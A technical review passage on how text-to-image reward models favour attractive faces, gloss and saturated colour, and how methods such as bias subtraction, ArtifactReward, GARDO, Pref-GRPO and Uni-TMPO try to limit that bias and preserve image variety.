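*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* proposes a correction for the bias it documents. The researchers want a score to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. For other prompts, they replace the score S with

Ŝ = S + β₀ · A + β₁

Here A is the attractiveness that a classifier predicts for the face. If the reward model favours attractive faces, β₀ is negative. The researchers choose β₀ and β₁ to minimise

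‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ · I(A; Ŝ)

The first term measures how far the correction moves the scores. The second is the *mutual information* between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when neither helps predict the other. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term.

The team generated 10,000 face images with each of five generators, fitted the correction on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 9,000. For HPSv3 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, the correction reduced the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 combinations of reward model and generator, the correlations after correction ranged from −0.01 to 0.11.

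Ordinary linear regression would give almost the same correction. It would set β₀ to −Cov(S, A)/Var(A), which makes the correlation on the fitting images exactly zero. The team's version leaves a small correlation because the first term discourages large changes. Reducing the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09 means subtracting about a quarter of a standard deviation of the score for each standard deviation of attractiveness.

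The constant β₁ makes no difference to training, because it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean and disappears from reward gradients.

The test covers only the scores of finished images. It doesn't cover training a generator on the adjusted score, which could undo the correction. With a negative β₀, the generator earns reward for any change that lowers predicted attractiveness, even if the face is no less attractive. The classifier may also rate malformed faces as unattractive, so the correction could reward the generator for producing them. As training changes the images, the relationship between S and A may change too, so a developer would need to refit β₀ on fresh images.

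The fit also pools images from many prompts, while GRPO compares images from a single prompt. If some prompts produce both higher scores and more attractive faces, the pooled correlation could be a poor estimate of the correlation within each prompt. Fitting β₀ on differences between images that share a prompt would avoid this.

The same formula could correct a preference for saturated colour, with average saturation as A. A program can calculate saturation directly from the pixels, so there is no classifier whose errors the diffusion model could learn to exploit. The developer would have to switch the correction off for prompts that ask for vivid colours.

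### Adding a penalty for a known flaw

Subtraction removes a reward model's preference, but it can't help when the model fails to detect a flaw, which Hong and colleagues found to be a common problem. They trained Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards: HPS alone, the object detector Grounding DINO alone, a vision-language model that scores how well the image matches the prompt, and HPS combined with Grounding DINO.

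Each reward mostly improved the scores most closely related to it. Training on HPS raised HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered object and prompt accuracy, and the run began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or the prompt-match judge had the opposite effect and produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images still looked oversaturated.

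All four runs also produced broken structures, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether reward models detect such flaws, the team collected 202 image pairs, each with a clean and a flawed image for the same prompt. If a reward model scores both images equally, that counts as half a correct answer.

| Scorer | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Accuracy |
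|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, HPS's 53% is indistinguishable from guessing. Grounding DINO fails differently, usually giving both images the same score because it still detects a malformed object, such as a chair with five legs.

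ArtifactReward is the team's own scorer. It asks Qwen2.5-VL, an existing vision-language model, whether an image contains unrealistic flaws, and compares the probabilities of the two answers:

R_artifact = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

The team used about 200 labelled images to improve the question instead of retraining the network. A program finds images that the current question gets wrong, a language model suggests why and rewrites the question, and the program keeps the versions that best separate clean images from flawed ones. One resulting question lists lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. Hong and colleagues don't say whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the images used to tune the question, so the 80% figure may be too high.

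The stronger evidence comes from training with ArtifactReward added to the HPS reward. GPT-4o rated the results on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge.

| Generator | Training reward | Prompt match | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 1B | None | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Janus-Pro 1B | HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Janus-Pro 1B | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
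| Janus-Pro 7B | None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Fine-tuning with HPS alone made the small generator's images more realistic and the large one's less so. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism well above the base model's for both generators. Aesthetic ratings were lower than with HPS alone, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, part of that drop is an intended effect of the correction.

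The benefit was smaller when the reward already included Grounding DINO. For the 7B generator, adding ArtifactReward to HPS and Grounding DINO still raised realism, from 0.57 to 0.65, but left prompt match unchanged and slightly lowered perceived quality on a second benchmark.

All of these ratings come from automatic judges, which may miss the same flaws as Qwen2.5-VL. The team also didn't measure diversity. A penalty for unrealistic images could push a generator towards photographs, despite the instruction to ignore artistic styles. A developer can check for this by comparing ArtifactReward's scores for clean photographs with its scores for clean flat illustrations.

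### Averaging reward models

Suppose two reward models measure the same quality Q but have different biases, b₁ and b₂. With weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, their combined score is

R = Q + w₁b₁ + w₂b₂

Combining two reward models with the right weights can cancel opposite biases, but no choice of weights removes a bias that both models share. HPSv2.1 and PickScore could show both effects, because they seem to differ in how they score colour, but both give higher scores to attractive faces. The numbers below are illustrative.

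| Feature | Bonus from the first model | Bonus from the second model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated colour | +0.03 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Attractive face | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

GRPO can even amplify the shared bias. Once the colour preferences cancel, the scores in a group may lie closer together. GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so a smaller spread enlarges the remaining bonus for attractive faces.

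Chen and colleagues tested the common combination of HPSv2.1 and CLIP on FLUX. Plain CLIP lacks HPSv2.1's strong preference for attractive faces, so adding CLIP should dilute that bias instead of opposing it.

| Measure | FLUX | DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1 | DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1 and CLIP | Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 | Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 and CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
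| CLIP | 0.315 | 0.293 | 0.286 | 0.283 | 0.317 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.581 | 0.517 | 0.636 |
| Identity similarity (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.252 | 0.391 | 0.276 |
| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.108 | 0.044 | 0.133 |
| Layout variety | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.523 | 0.389 | 0.506 |
| Tonal variety | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.344 | 0.168 | 0.316 |

With DanceGRPO, adding CLIP made faces more varied than FLUX's and recovered more than half of the lost tonal variety. But style coverage fell further, from 0.130 to 0.108, and the CLIP score also fell, even though CLIP was now part of the reward. With Flow-GRPO, every measure of variety improved, including style coverage, so adding CLIP doesn't always reduce style coverage.

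HPSv2.1 rose less in both combined runs, which may explain some of the extra variety.

Choosing the weights is also difficult, because one reward may be easier to raise than another. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 on both PickScore and a reward for legible text. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91, but PickScore finished at 21.60, slightly below the base model's 21.70.

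### Rewards that don't penalise detail

CLIP can also be a poor second reward model because, Ba and colleagues argue, it gives lower scores to images with detail the prompt doesn't mention. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with CLIP as the only reward, the average aesthetic score fell from 6.29 to 5.18. They built two replacements, ICT and HP.

ICT, short for "image-contained text", measures how much of the prompt appears in the image. Its training labels start from CLIP's score but stop rising at a threshold θ:

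label = min(CLIP(image, prompt)/θ, 1)

An image that matches well enough gets the full label of 1, so small drops in CLIP's score caused by extra detail no longer matter. The team also gave a label of 1 to all 360,000 images in a new set that modern generators had made from enriched prompts. HP, which ignores the prompt, learned to rank these new images above older images that people had preferred, and to rank those older images above ones people had rejected.

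Ba and colleagues report that multiplying the two scores together gives an average accuracy of 88.8%, compared with 79.0% for PickScore. The advantage comes entirely from pairs that include one of the new images.

| Scorer | Pairs that people voted on | New image against the older preferred image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| ICT | 64.7% | 100% |
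| HP | 65.0% | 100% |
| ICT and HP multiplied | 66.4% | 100% |

The team always counted the new image as correct, so a perfect score in the last column may mean only that ICT and HP can recognise images from newer generators. On pairs that people voted on, both did about as well as plain CLIP.

Training on HP raised the aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo from 6.29 to 6.45 and made its compressed image files about 7% larger, which suggests the images contain more detail. Using HP removes a penalty for detail but may introduce a bonus for it. Because HP doesn't take the prompt as input, it can't adjust its score when a user asks for an empty background.

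### A separate target for each prompt

In later work, Ba and colleagues combined ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS without a fixed weighted sum. Their method, Pareto-guided optimal transport, first generates 50 images for each prompt and scores them with every reward model. One image *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The images that no other image dominates form the *Pareto frontier*.

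Suppose three images have ICT and HP scores of (0.90, 0.74), (0.86, 0.80) and (0.85, 0.73). Neither of the first two dominates the other, and both dominate the third, so the first two form the frontier. Training is then meant to move the third image's scores towards the frontier.

*Optimal transport* is used to choose which frontier image each weaker image should move towards. It matches the two sets so that the total squared distance between their scores is as small as possible. In the example, the third image is closer to the first (0.0026) than to the second (0.0050). When there are several weaker images, they can't all be matched to the nearest frontier image, because every frontier image must receive a share.

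Using the squared distance to a target changes the training in a way that subtracting a constant does not. With an ordinary reward, the gradient is just as strong however high the score already is, whereas the gradient of a squared distance shrinks as an image approaches its target. The target reflects what the generator can achieve for that prompt.

During training, GPT-4o also checks for early signs of damage. If it finds any, the program drops the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o's judgements matched those of human experts in 90.5% of 200 test cases. In the main experiment, ICT and HP were the reward models that remained after this process. The program then replaced the fixed targets with better-scoring images from the current batch, so the targets' scores could keep rising.

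The trained generator beat the base model on both ICT and HP for 48.0% of prompts, compared with 36.2% after training on HP alone. If the generator and the base model were equally good and the two scores were independent, the figure would be about 25%. Ten annotators preferred the trained generator's images to the base model's in 76% of comparisons, and to the HP-only generator's in 61%.

None of the weighted sums in the comparison used only ICT and HP, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from optimal transport and how much from dropping the other two rewards. Calling ICT and HP "strong" is also doubtful, because the label is based on the same average accuracies that include the constructed pairs.

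A Pareto frontier also doesn't remove a bias that both rewards share. If gloss raises both scores, the glossy cups will form the frontier and training will move the flat poster towards them. Spreading images across the frontier preserves different trade-offs between the rewards, but images with different trade-offs can still look alike, and the main results include no measure of visual variety.

### Retraining with two prompts for one image

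If every available reward model shares a bias, the remaining option is to change what one of them learns. Newer preference data alone are not enough, as HPSv3's biases show.

Preference training can also weaken a network's ability to understand a picture. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model on ImageReward's comparisons, and its accuracy on tests of composition, position and counting fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. They report a larger gap between HPSv3 and Qwen2.5-VL, but HPSv3's developers say they started from the older Qwen2-VL, so part of that gap may come from the difference between the two Qwen versions.

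Su and colleagues' remedy, *CrossPairs*, adds training pairs of one image with two prompts. For example, given a photograph of three dogs, the reward model must score "three dogs" above "four dogs". The team made about 37,000 such pairs from existing datasets and mixed them with about 120,000 ordinary comparisons.

| Training data | Accuracy on human preferences | Accuracy on visual tests | GenEval after training a generator |
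|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 66.3% | 78.4% | About 39% |
| With CrossPairs | 66.3% | 85.3% | 61.5% |

The last column shows the results of training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each reward model for 50 iterations. Both trained generators averaged 6.42 on the aesthetic predictor, so the large improvement in requested content came with no measurable drop in aesthetic score.

CrossPairs don't remove a preference for gloss, however. During reward-model training, a bonus that depends only on the image cancels when the scores are subtracted, so training on these pairs neither adds nor corrects it. The reward model still learns the bonus from ordinary comparisons, and its finished score includes it. SRPO's difference reward keeps the bonus out because it subtracts the scores while training the generator.

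The method could still help a prompt override a bias. Su and colleagues' pairs cover objects, colours, counts and positions, but a developer could add pairs for style, such as a flat poster with the prompts "flat illustration" and "glossy 3D render". The reward model might then respond strongly enough to the requested style to outweigh its bonus for gloss when a user asks for a flat picture. Scoring the same matched pairs before and after retraining would show whether it does.

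### Learning the reward from reference images

Adv-GRPO, a method from Mao and colleagues, keeps retraining the reward model while the generator is being trained. It trains the reward model to distinguish the generator's images from a set of reference images, and rewards the generator for images that resemble the references.

In theory, such a reward can correct itself. For an ideal classifier that sees equal numbers of both kinds of image, the probability that image x is a reference is

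D(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_gen(x))

where p_ref and p_gen are how often such an image occurs among the references and the generator's outputs. Suppose 20% of the references are glossy but 60% of the outputs are. A glossy image then scores 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25, and a flat one scores 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 0.67. Training pushes the generator away from gloss until the shares match, when both kinds of image score 0.5. A fixed reward model would go on paying the same bonus for gloss.

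The version based on PickScore follows this idea only loosely. It retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image network only when the generator's average score exceeds that of the references, so the original bias can affect training until then. Stable Diffusion 3 trained this way had an average PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 with Flow-GRPO, but human evaluators preferred its images for quality in 70.0% of comparisons. Quality was still worse than the base model's, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some of PickScore's bias remains.

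They therefore replaced PickScore with DINOv2, which wasn't trained on human votes. They froze the network and trained only a small classifier on its features, using both the whole image and randomly chosen patches. Evaluators preferred the generator trained with this reward to the base model for quality, prompt match and aesthetics, with a 72.4% win rate for aesthetics. The GenEval score also rose from 0.61 to 0.69, although the classifier doesn't take the prompt as input.

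This avoids the biases of preference votes but introduces those of the reference images. Mao and colleagues generated their reference images with another model, Qwen-Image, so any look common to Qwen-Image's pictures becomes part of the target. To demonstrate the effect, they switched to anime or science-fiction references, and Stable Diffusion 3 took on each style.

The classifier may also reward incidental differences, such as sharpness or the way Qwen-Image draws skin. It scores one image at a time, so it discourages repetition only if it keeps learning to recognise whatever the generator overproduces. The team reports no diversity scores that would show whether this happens. A developer who wants to preserve flat posters should include enough of them among the references, then check that the trained generator still makes them when prompted.

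## Restraining the training and rewarding variety

A developer can also leave the reward model as it is and change how the generator learns from its scores. Some methods limit how far training can move the generator or give small score differences less influence. Others favour images that differ from one another. A developer can use these methods without knowing the reward model's biases, but most of the methods treat a score gain that comes from bias the same as one that comes from better quality.

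### What a KL penalty protects and what it costs

In their Flow-GRPO experiments, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, each with and without a KL penalty, then measured image quality on a separate set of prompts. The DeQA scorer in the table is built on a multimodal language model and rates low-level faults such as distortion and damaged texture.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on that reward | ImageReward | DeQA |
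|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 0.87 | 4.07 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 0.44 | 2.77 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 1.03 | 4.01 |
| Legible text | No | 0.93 | 0.58 | 3.66 |
| Legible text | Yes | 0.92 | 0.95 | 4.06 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 1.24 | 4.16 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 1.28 | 4.22 |

For GenEval and legible text, the penalty prevented most of the damage and barely lowered the final score. The two PickScore runs look equally good in the table, but without the penalty the generator produced nearly the same image from every random seed. Liu and colleagues report that the penalty prevented this collapse, although they support the claim with example images, not a diversity score. In the PickScore runs by Liu, Li and colleagues, however, a penalty preserved very little diversity.

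The main drawback of the penalty is that Liu and colleagues had to train for longer to match the reward of the unpenalised runs. In a study by He and colleagues, training instead lasted a fixed 2,000 steps and taught the same generator to draw the right number of objects, using prompts that asked for one to nine.

| KL strength β | Accuracy on trained counts | Accuracy on ten objects |
|---|---|---|
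| Base model | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.77 | 0.28 |

A strong penalty for moving away from the base model limited how well the generator learned to count, which is a useful skill rather than a bias. The base model almost never draws ten objects correctly, so the generator has to move away from it to learn this.

The penalty also reduces the effects of bias and quality by the same factor. At the optimum of the penalised objective, doubling β halves the effect that differences in bias and in quality have on the log-odds between two looks. If the bias towards gloss outweighs a flat poster's better quality at one value of β, it does so at every value, and a stronger penalty only makes the shift towards gloss smaller.

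Another experiment by He and colleagues suggests that the damage can return with more training. They used DiffusionNFT, an algorithm that doesn't need the probabilities of individual denoising steps, to train on GenEval with β at 0.04. Between steps 400 and 1,200, the GenEval score rose from 0.72 to 0.90, while two held-out scores fell, HPSv3 from 11.51 to 10.04 and the aesthetic score from 4.87 to 4.55. HPSv3 was still above the base model's 9.70.

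### GARDO: penalising only the suspicious scores

He and colleagues argue that most images don't need a penalty, because their scores are reliable enough. Their method, GARDO, looks for images that the training reward ranks much higher than other reward models do. For each image x, the program calculates

U(x) = w(R_proxy(x)) − average of w(R_aux(x))

Here w is the share of the other images in the batch that score lower. The auxiliary scores R_aux come from the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. Suppose an image of a glossy cup scores higher than 95% of the other images on the training reward, 40% on the aesthetic predictor and 60% on ImageReward. Its U is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, so its high training score is suspicious.

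At first, the program applies the KL penalty only to the 10% of images with the highest U. It increases this share by a tenth if the average U rises above its recent range, and reduces it by a tenth if the average falls below. The auxiliary scores are never part of the reward. When He and colleagues added them to a reward for legible text, with a weight of 0.1 each, the generator took much longer to learn to write.

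GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator when the divergence passes a threshold, or after at most 100 updates. This keeps the penalty from growing large enough to stall training, but the penalty no longer ties the generator to the base model. Suppose gloss earns 0.02 more reward than a flat finish and β is 0.02. If training reached the optimum before each replacement, and the penalty applied to every image, the odds of gloss would grow 2.7-fold in the first round and 148-fold over five rounds. Real rounds are much shorter, but the example shows how a moving reference can slow a drift without limiting its final size.

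The last part of GARDO encourages variety. It uses the image encoder DINOv3 to turn each image in a group into an embedding, then finds the cosine distance d from each image to its nearest neighbour in the group. If an image's advantage is positive, GARDO multiplies it by d. If two images each have an advantage of 1, but their distances are 0.25 and 0.05, the more unusual one gets five times as much credit. He and colleagues describe this as amplifying the reward for diverse images, but the distances are usually well below 1, so the rule mostly works by shrinking the credit for near-copies. It leaves negative advantages unchanged, so the generator can't get credit for unusual images that score poorly.

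The next table compares runs of 2,000 steps on the GenEval reward, starting from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| Training method | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01, no division by the group's spread | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity rule | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
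| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached the same GenEval score as unpenalised GRPO and lost much less on the held-out metrics, though its PickScore and HPSv3 scores were slightly below the base model's. The ordinary penalty did better on those two metrics but reached a GenEval score of only 0.81. A developer with time to train for longer might therefore still prefer the ordinary penalty.

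He and colleagues also report results for the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, but GARDO uses both to choose which images to penalise, so neither counts as a held-out metric. The diversity score has a similar weakness because it uses the same DINOv3 embeddings as the diversity rule.

GARDO's diversity rule doesn't guarantee that variety will survive. In an outside test, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization*, trained FLUX with GARDO and measured diversity with DINOv2. Diversity rose from 0.211 to 0.235 with GenEval as the reward, but fell from 0.214 to 0.209 with PickScore. In He and colleagues' own test with DiffusionNFT, diversity was 14.57 with GARDO, compared with 13.87 with the ordinary penalty and 21.84 for the base model.

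### When the auxiliary models share the bias

GARDO can only detect a bias if the auxiliary models rank the images differently from the reward being optimised. If the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward place the glossy cup above 92% and 94% of the batch respectively, its U falls to 0.02 and it probably won't be penalised.

He and colleagues' main experiments avoided this problem, because their training rewards checked only objects or legible text. Models trained on human ratings are well suited to detecting when such a reward is producing ugly pictures. They are a less reliable check on HPSv2, which was also trained on human preferences. He and colleagues also trained FLUX on HPSv2, and report that GARDO had better held-out scores than both the base model and ordinary Flow-GRPO. But those scores may share HPSv2's biases, and the team didn't check for specific ones, such as a preference for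 attractive faces.

In the earlier audits, HPSv2.1 favoured attractive faces much more consistently than ImageReward or the aesthetic predictor did. Images with such faces would therefore often rank higher on HPSv2.1 than on the auxiliary models, and GARDO could flag some of them. It would probably be less useful against saturated colour, which ImageReward also seems to favour. Developers should choose auxiliary models that barely respond to the feature they are worried about.

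GARDO can also flag good images. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so it may rank a plain poster low even when the user asked for one. If the training reward correctly ranks the poster high, the disagreement triggers the penalty. When GARDO correctly flags an image, the penalty counteracts the update, but the image keeps its full advantage, so the reward still trains the model towards glossy images.

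### Replacing scores with win rates

To stop GRPO from enlarging trivial gaps between scores, Wang and colleagues replace the scores with win rates in a method called Pref-GRPO. A model called UnifiedReward-Think compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

wᵢ = (number of images that image i beats) / (G − 1)

GRPO then calculates advantages from the win rates in the usual way. The team trained FLUX this way with groups of eight images on 64 GPUs, and compared the result with Flow-GRPO using ordinary scores. They tested all the generators on UniGenBench, their own benchmark of 600 prompts, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each requested feature.

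| Training reward | UniGenBench overall | Requested style | PickScore | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX) | 61.3 | 83.9 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 75.2 | 22.62 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 84.9 | 22.61 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 86.1 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| Win rates (Pref-GRPO) | 69.5 | 88.4 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

After training on HPSv2, FLUX produced the requested style less often, although both held-out quality scores rose. This would be expected if a single look was starting to override the prompt. Pref-GRPO did best on every measure, and the team's examples lack the oversaturation and darkness of the other runs. But the comparison changes both the judge and the form of the reward, so either could explain the gain over UnifiedReward.

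Win rates discard the size of a score difference but keep its direction. Suppose four images are equally good and the judge always picks the glossier of two. Their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which give advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The largest of these are nearly as large as those in the advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4 that GRPO can produce from score gaps of 0.001. Win rates help more if the judge's choices between near-equal images vary, because the errors then tend to cancel across comparisons. They can also help if the judge is better at comparing two images than at scoring one.

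He et al. object that all these comparisons take a lot of computation. A group of eight images has 28 pairs, and a group of 24 has 276. They suggest keeping the scores but not dividing by their spread. In their unpenalised GenEval run, removing the division raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91 and diversity from 15.60 to 15.91, so the division caused little of the damage there. It may matter more with a reward such as HPSv2, which often gives similar images almost the same score.

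### Taking gradients from a flattened reward

Win rates are no help to reward-gradient methods, which follow the slope of the score. For these methods, Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, replace an image's score with the lowest score in a small neighbourhood around it:

r_flat(x) = min r(x + δ), over all changes δ smaller than ρ

Searching the whole neighbourhood would take too long, so the program takes a single step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. For a small step, this gives

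r_flat(x) ≈ r(x) − ρ · ‖∇r(x)‖

An image therefore loses reward in proportion to how steeply the score changes around it. With ρ at 0.01, the value Kim and Sim chose, an image where the slope is 5 loses 0.05, and one where the slope is 0.2 loses 0.002. This should help against noise patterns that depend on exact pixel values, but much less against a broad preference for gloss, because slightly altered versions of a glossy cup are all glossy too.

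The program applies the same idea to the generator's weights. It moves them slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, calculates the update at that point, and applies it to the original weights. Each change helped on its own, and combining them usually worked best.

Kim and Sim support the idea by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT. The sharper the reward became around the generator's images, the lower their PickScore (a correlation of −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). However, they took these measurements over the course of training, so anything else that changed during that time could also explain the correlations.

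The flattened reward raised PickScore, which the training didn't use, with several generators and methods:

| Generator and method | Base model | Ordinary reward | Flattened reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignProp | 20.55 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ReFL | 20.55 | 21.96 | 22.13 |
| SDXL, ReFL | 22.56 | 22.66 | 23.08 |
| FLUX, ReFL | 22.51 | 22.57 | 22.64 |

The largest gain came in an AlignProp run where the ordinary version raised the training reward only from 23.57 to 24.93, while the flattened version raised it to 32.02. Flattening seems to have made the optimisation more effective in that run, as well as limiting reward hacking.

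Kim and Sim also used FID, a distance between two sets of images, to measure how far the trained generators' images had moved from the base model's. Flattening reduced the distance from 76.4 to 48.7 for ReFL but increased it from 88.8 to 92.9 for DRTune, another reward-gradient method. FID doesn't separately measure how varied the images for a single prompt are, so these results don't show whether flattening preserves that variety. In a study with 17 people, raters favoured the flattened versions, but Kim and Sim consider the study too small to be conclusive.

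### Giving every good image a share

*Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* introduces a method, Uni-TMPO, that trains towards a chosen mixture of outputs instead of the highest average reward. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images, 27 in the main experiments. The program standardises their rewards within the group, as GRPO does, then turns the results R̃ᵢ into target shares:

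qᵢ = exp(γ · R̃ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(γ · R̃ⱼ)

A larger γ concentrates the target on the best images. The program also adds up the log-probabilities of the random denoising steps that led to each image. Applying the same formula to these totals, without γ, gives the generator's current shares pᵢ within the group. Training reduces the KL divergence from q to p. For each image, the update is proportional to qᵢ − pᵢ, so it raises the image's probability if its share is below the target and lowers it if above.

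Suppose two good images have standardised rewards of 1, two poor ones have −1, and γ is 1. The target shares are about 44%, 44%, 6% and 6%. If the generator's current shares are 70%, 18%, 6% and 6%, the update makes the first image less likely and the second more likely, although their rewards are equal. GRPO would give both good images the same positive advantage and push towards making both more likely.

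Uni-TMPO's target gives equal shares to two images with equal rewards, even if the base model made one far more often, whereas a KL penalty preserves the base model's imbalances. But a look gets a share only if it appears in the group, so Uni-TMPO can do little for looks that the generator almost never produces.

Ma and colleagues trained FLUX on PickScore with several methods. In the table, cosine diversity uses DINOv2 embeddings, and LGMD detects near-copies. Higher values of both mean more variety.

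| Generator | PickScore | HPS | Cosine diversity | LGMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 22.60 | 0.310 | 0.214 | −0.056 |
| Flow-GRPO | 24.23 | 0.381 | 0.212 | −0.104 |
| GARDO | 23.98 | 0.347 | 0.209 | −0.057 |
| Uni-TMPO | 24.30 | 0.380 | 0.258 | 0.199 |

Uni-TMPO matched Flow-GRPO's rewards while producing clearly more varied images than FLUX. Neither diversity measure is part of the training objective, so this result is stronger evidence than GARDO's own diversity score. However, Flow-GRPO hardly reduced cosine diversity in this test, so there was little collapse for Uni-TMPO to prevent on that measure. Uni-TMPO took 68 seconds per training iteration, compared with 109 for Flow-GRPO, partly because the images in a group share some of their denoising steps.

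### What counts as different

Any method that directly rewards variety needs a way to measure it. Uni-TMPO needs no such measure because it relies only on rewards and probabilities. iADD, which changes how the generator explores, doesn't need one either.

| Method | Measure of difference used in training | How it encourages variety |
|---|---|---|
| GARDO | DINOv3 distance to the nearest image in the group | Gives near-copies less credit |
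| DRIFT | DreamSim similarity | Uses visual similarity in training and avoids extreme scores |
| iADD | None | Trains a few denoising steps at first; branches promising paths |
| Uni-TMPO | None | Gives each image a target share based on its reward |

*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) updates only five of the 20 denoising steps at first, then 10, 15 and finally all 20. It also drops unpromising paths and duplicates promising ones while generating training images. The team argues that training only the late steps, as one earlier method does, limits how much the generator can change an image's overall structure. In their tests, updating any five steps preserved more diversity than updating all 20 at a similar reward.

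When Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained to raise its CLIP score on prompts about animals doing unusual things, iADD reached 0.383 and DanceGRPO 0.389. The average visual difference between images from the same prompt was 0.769 for iADD and 0.762 for DanceGRPO, a gap of less than 1%. Combining iADD with GRPO raised the CLIP score to 0.413 and the average visual difference to 0.778. The improvement in reward is therefore much clearer than the improvement in within-prompt diversity.

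*DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the similar faces and camera angles that GRPO can produce. It reports greater diversity at comparable quality throughout training, and a wider range of image features, as measured by Inception, an image-recognition network.

Such features may capture little about surface finish. If a network gives more weight to objects and layout than to surface texture, it can place a glossy cup on a table far from a glossy cup on a beach, but close to a matt cup on the same table.

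### Many versions of the same glossy cup

A generator can therefore receive a diversity bonus for changing the room, the camera angle and the shape of the cup while making every cup glossy. Within-prompt diversity would look healthy even though every image showed the bias towards gloss.

GARDO's protection against strange failures makes this more likely. Suppose a group of 24 images contains 21 glossy cups that score 0.32 and three flat posters that score 0.30. The posters are the most unusual images in the group, but their advantages are negative, so the diversity rule gives them no credit and only redistributes credit among the glossy cups.

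Uni-TMPO does give the posters a share, but the share shrinks as they become rarer. When a group contains only two score levels, and a fraction f of the images has the lower one, standardising turns the gap between them into

1 / √(f · (1 − f))

The original size of the gap has no effect after standardisation. With 12 posters and 12 glossy cups, the standardised gap is 2, and at γ = 1 each cup's target is about 7 times a poster's. With three posters and 21 cups, the gap is about 3 and each cup's target is about 21 times a poster's. A tiny preference for gloss could therefore disfavour flat images more strongly as they become rarer. Real groups vary in quality, which weakens the effect, and a smaller γ weakens it further.

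The results for Uni-TMPO neither confirm nor rule out this problem. Ma and colleagues show examples that vary in palette, lighting and visual style, so the method doesn't only rearrange objects. But it also raised the HPS score almost as much as Flow-GRPO did, which could reflect better images, biases that PickScore and HPS share, or both.

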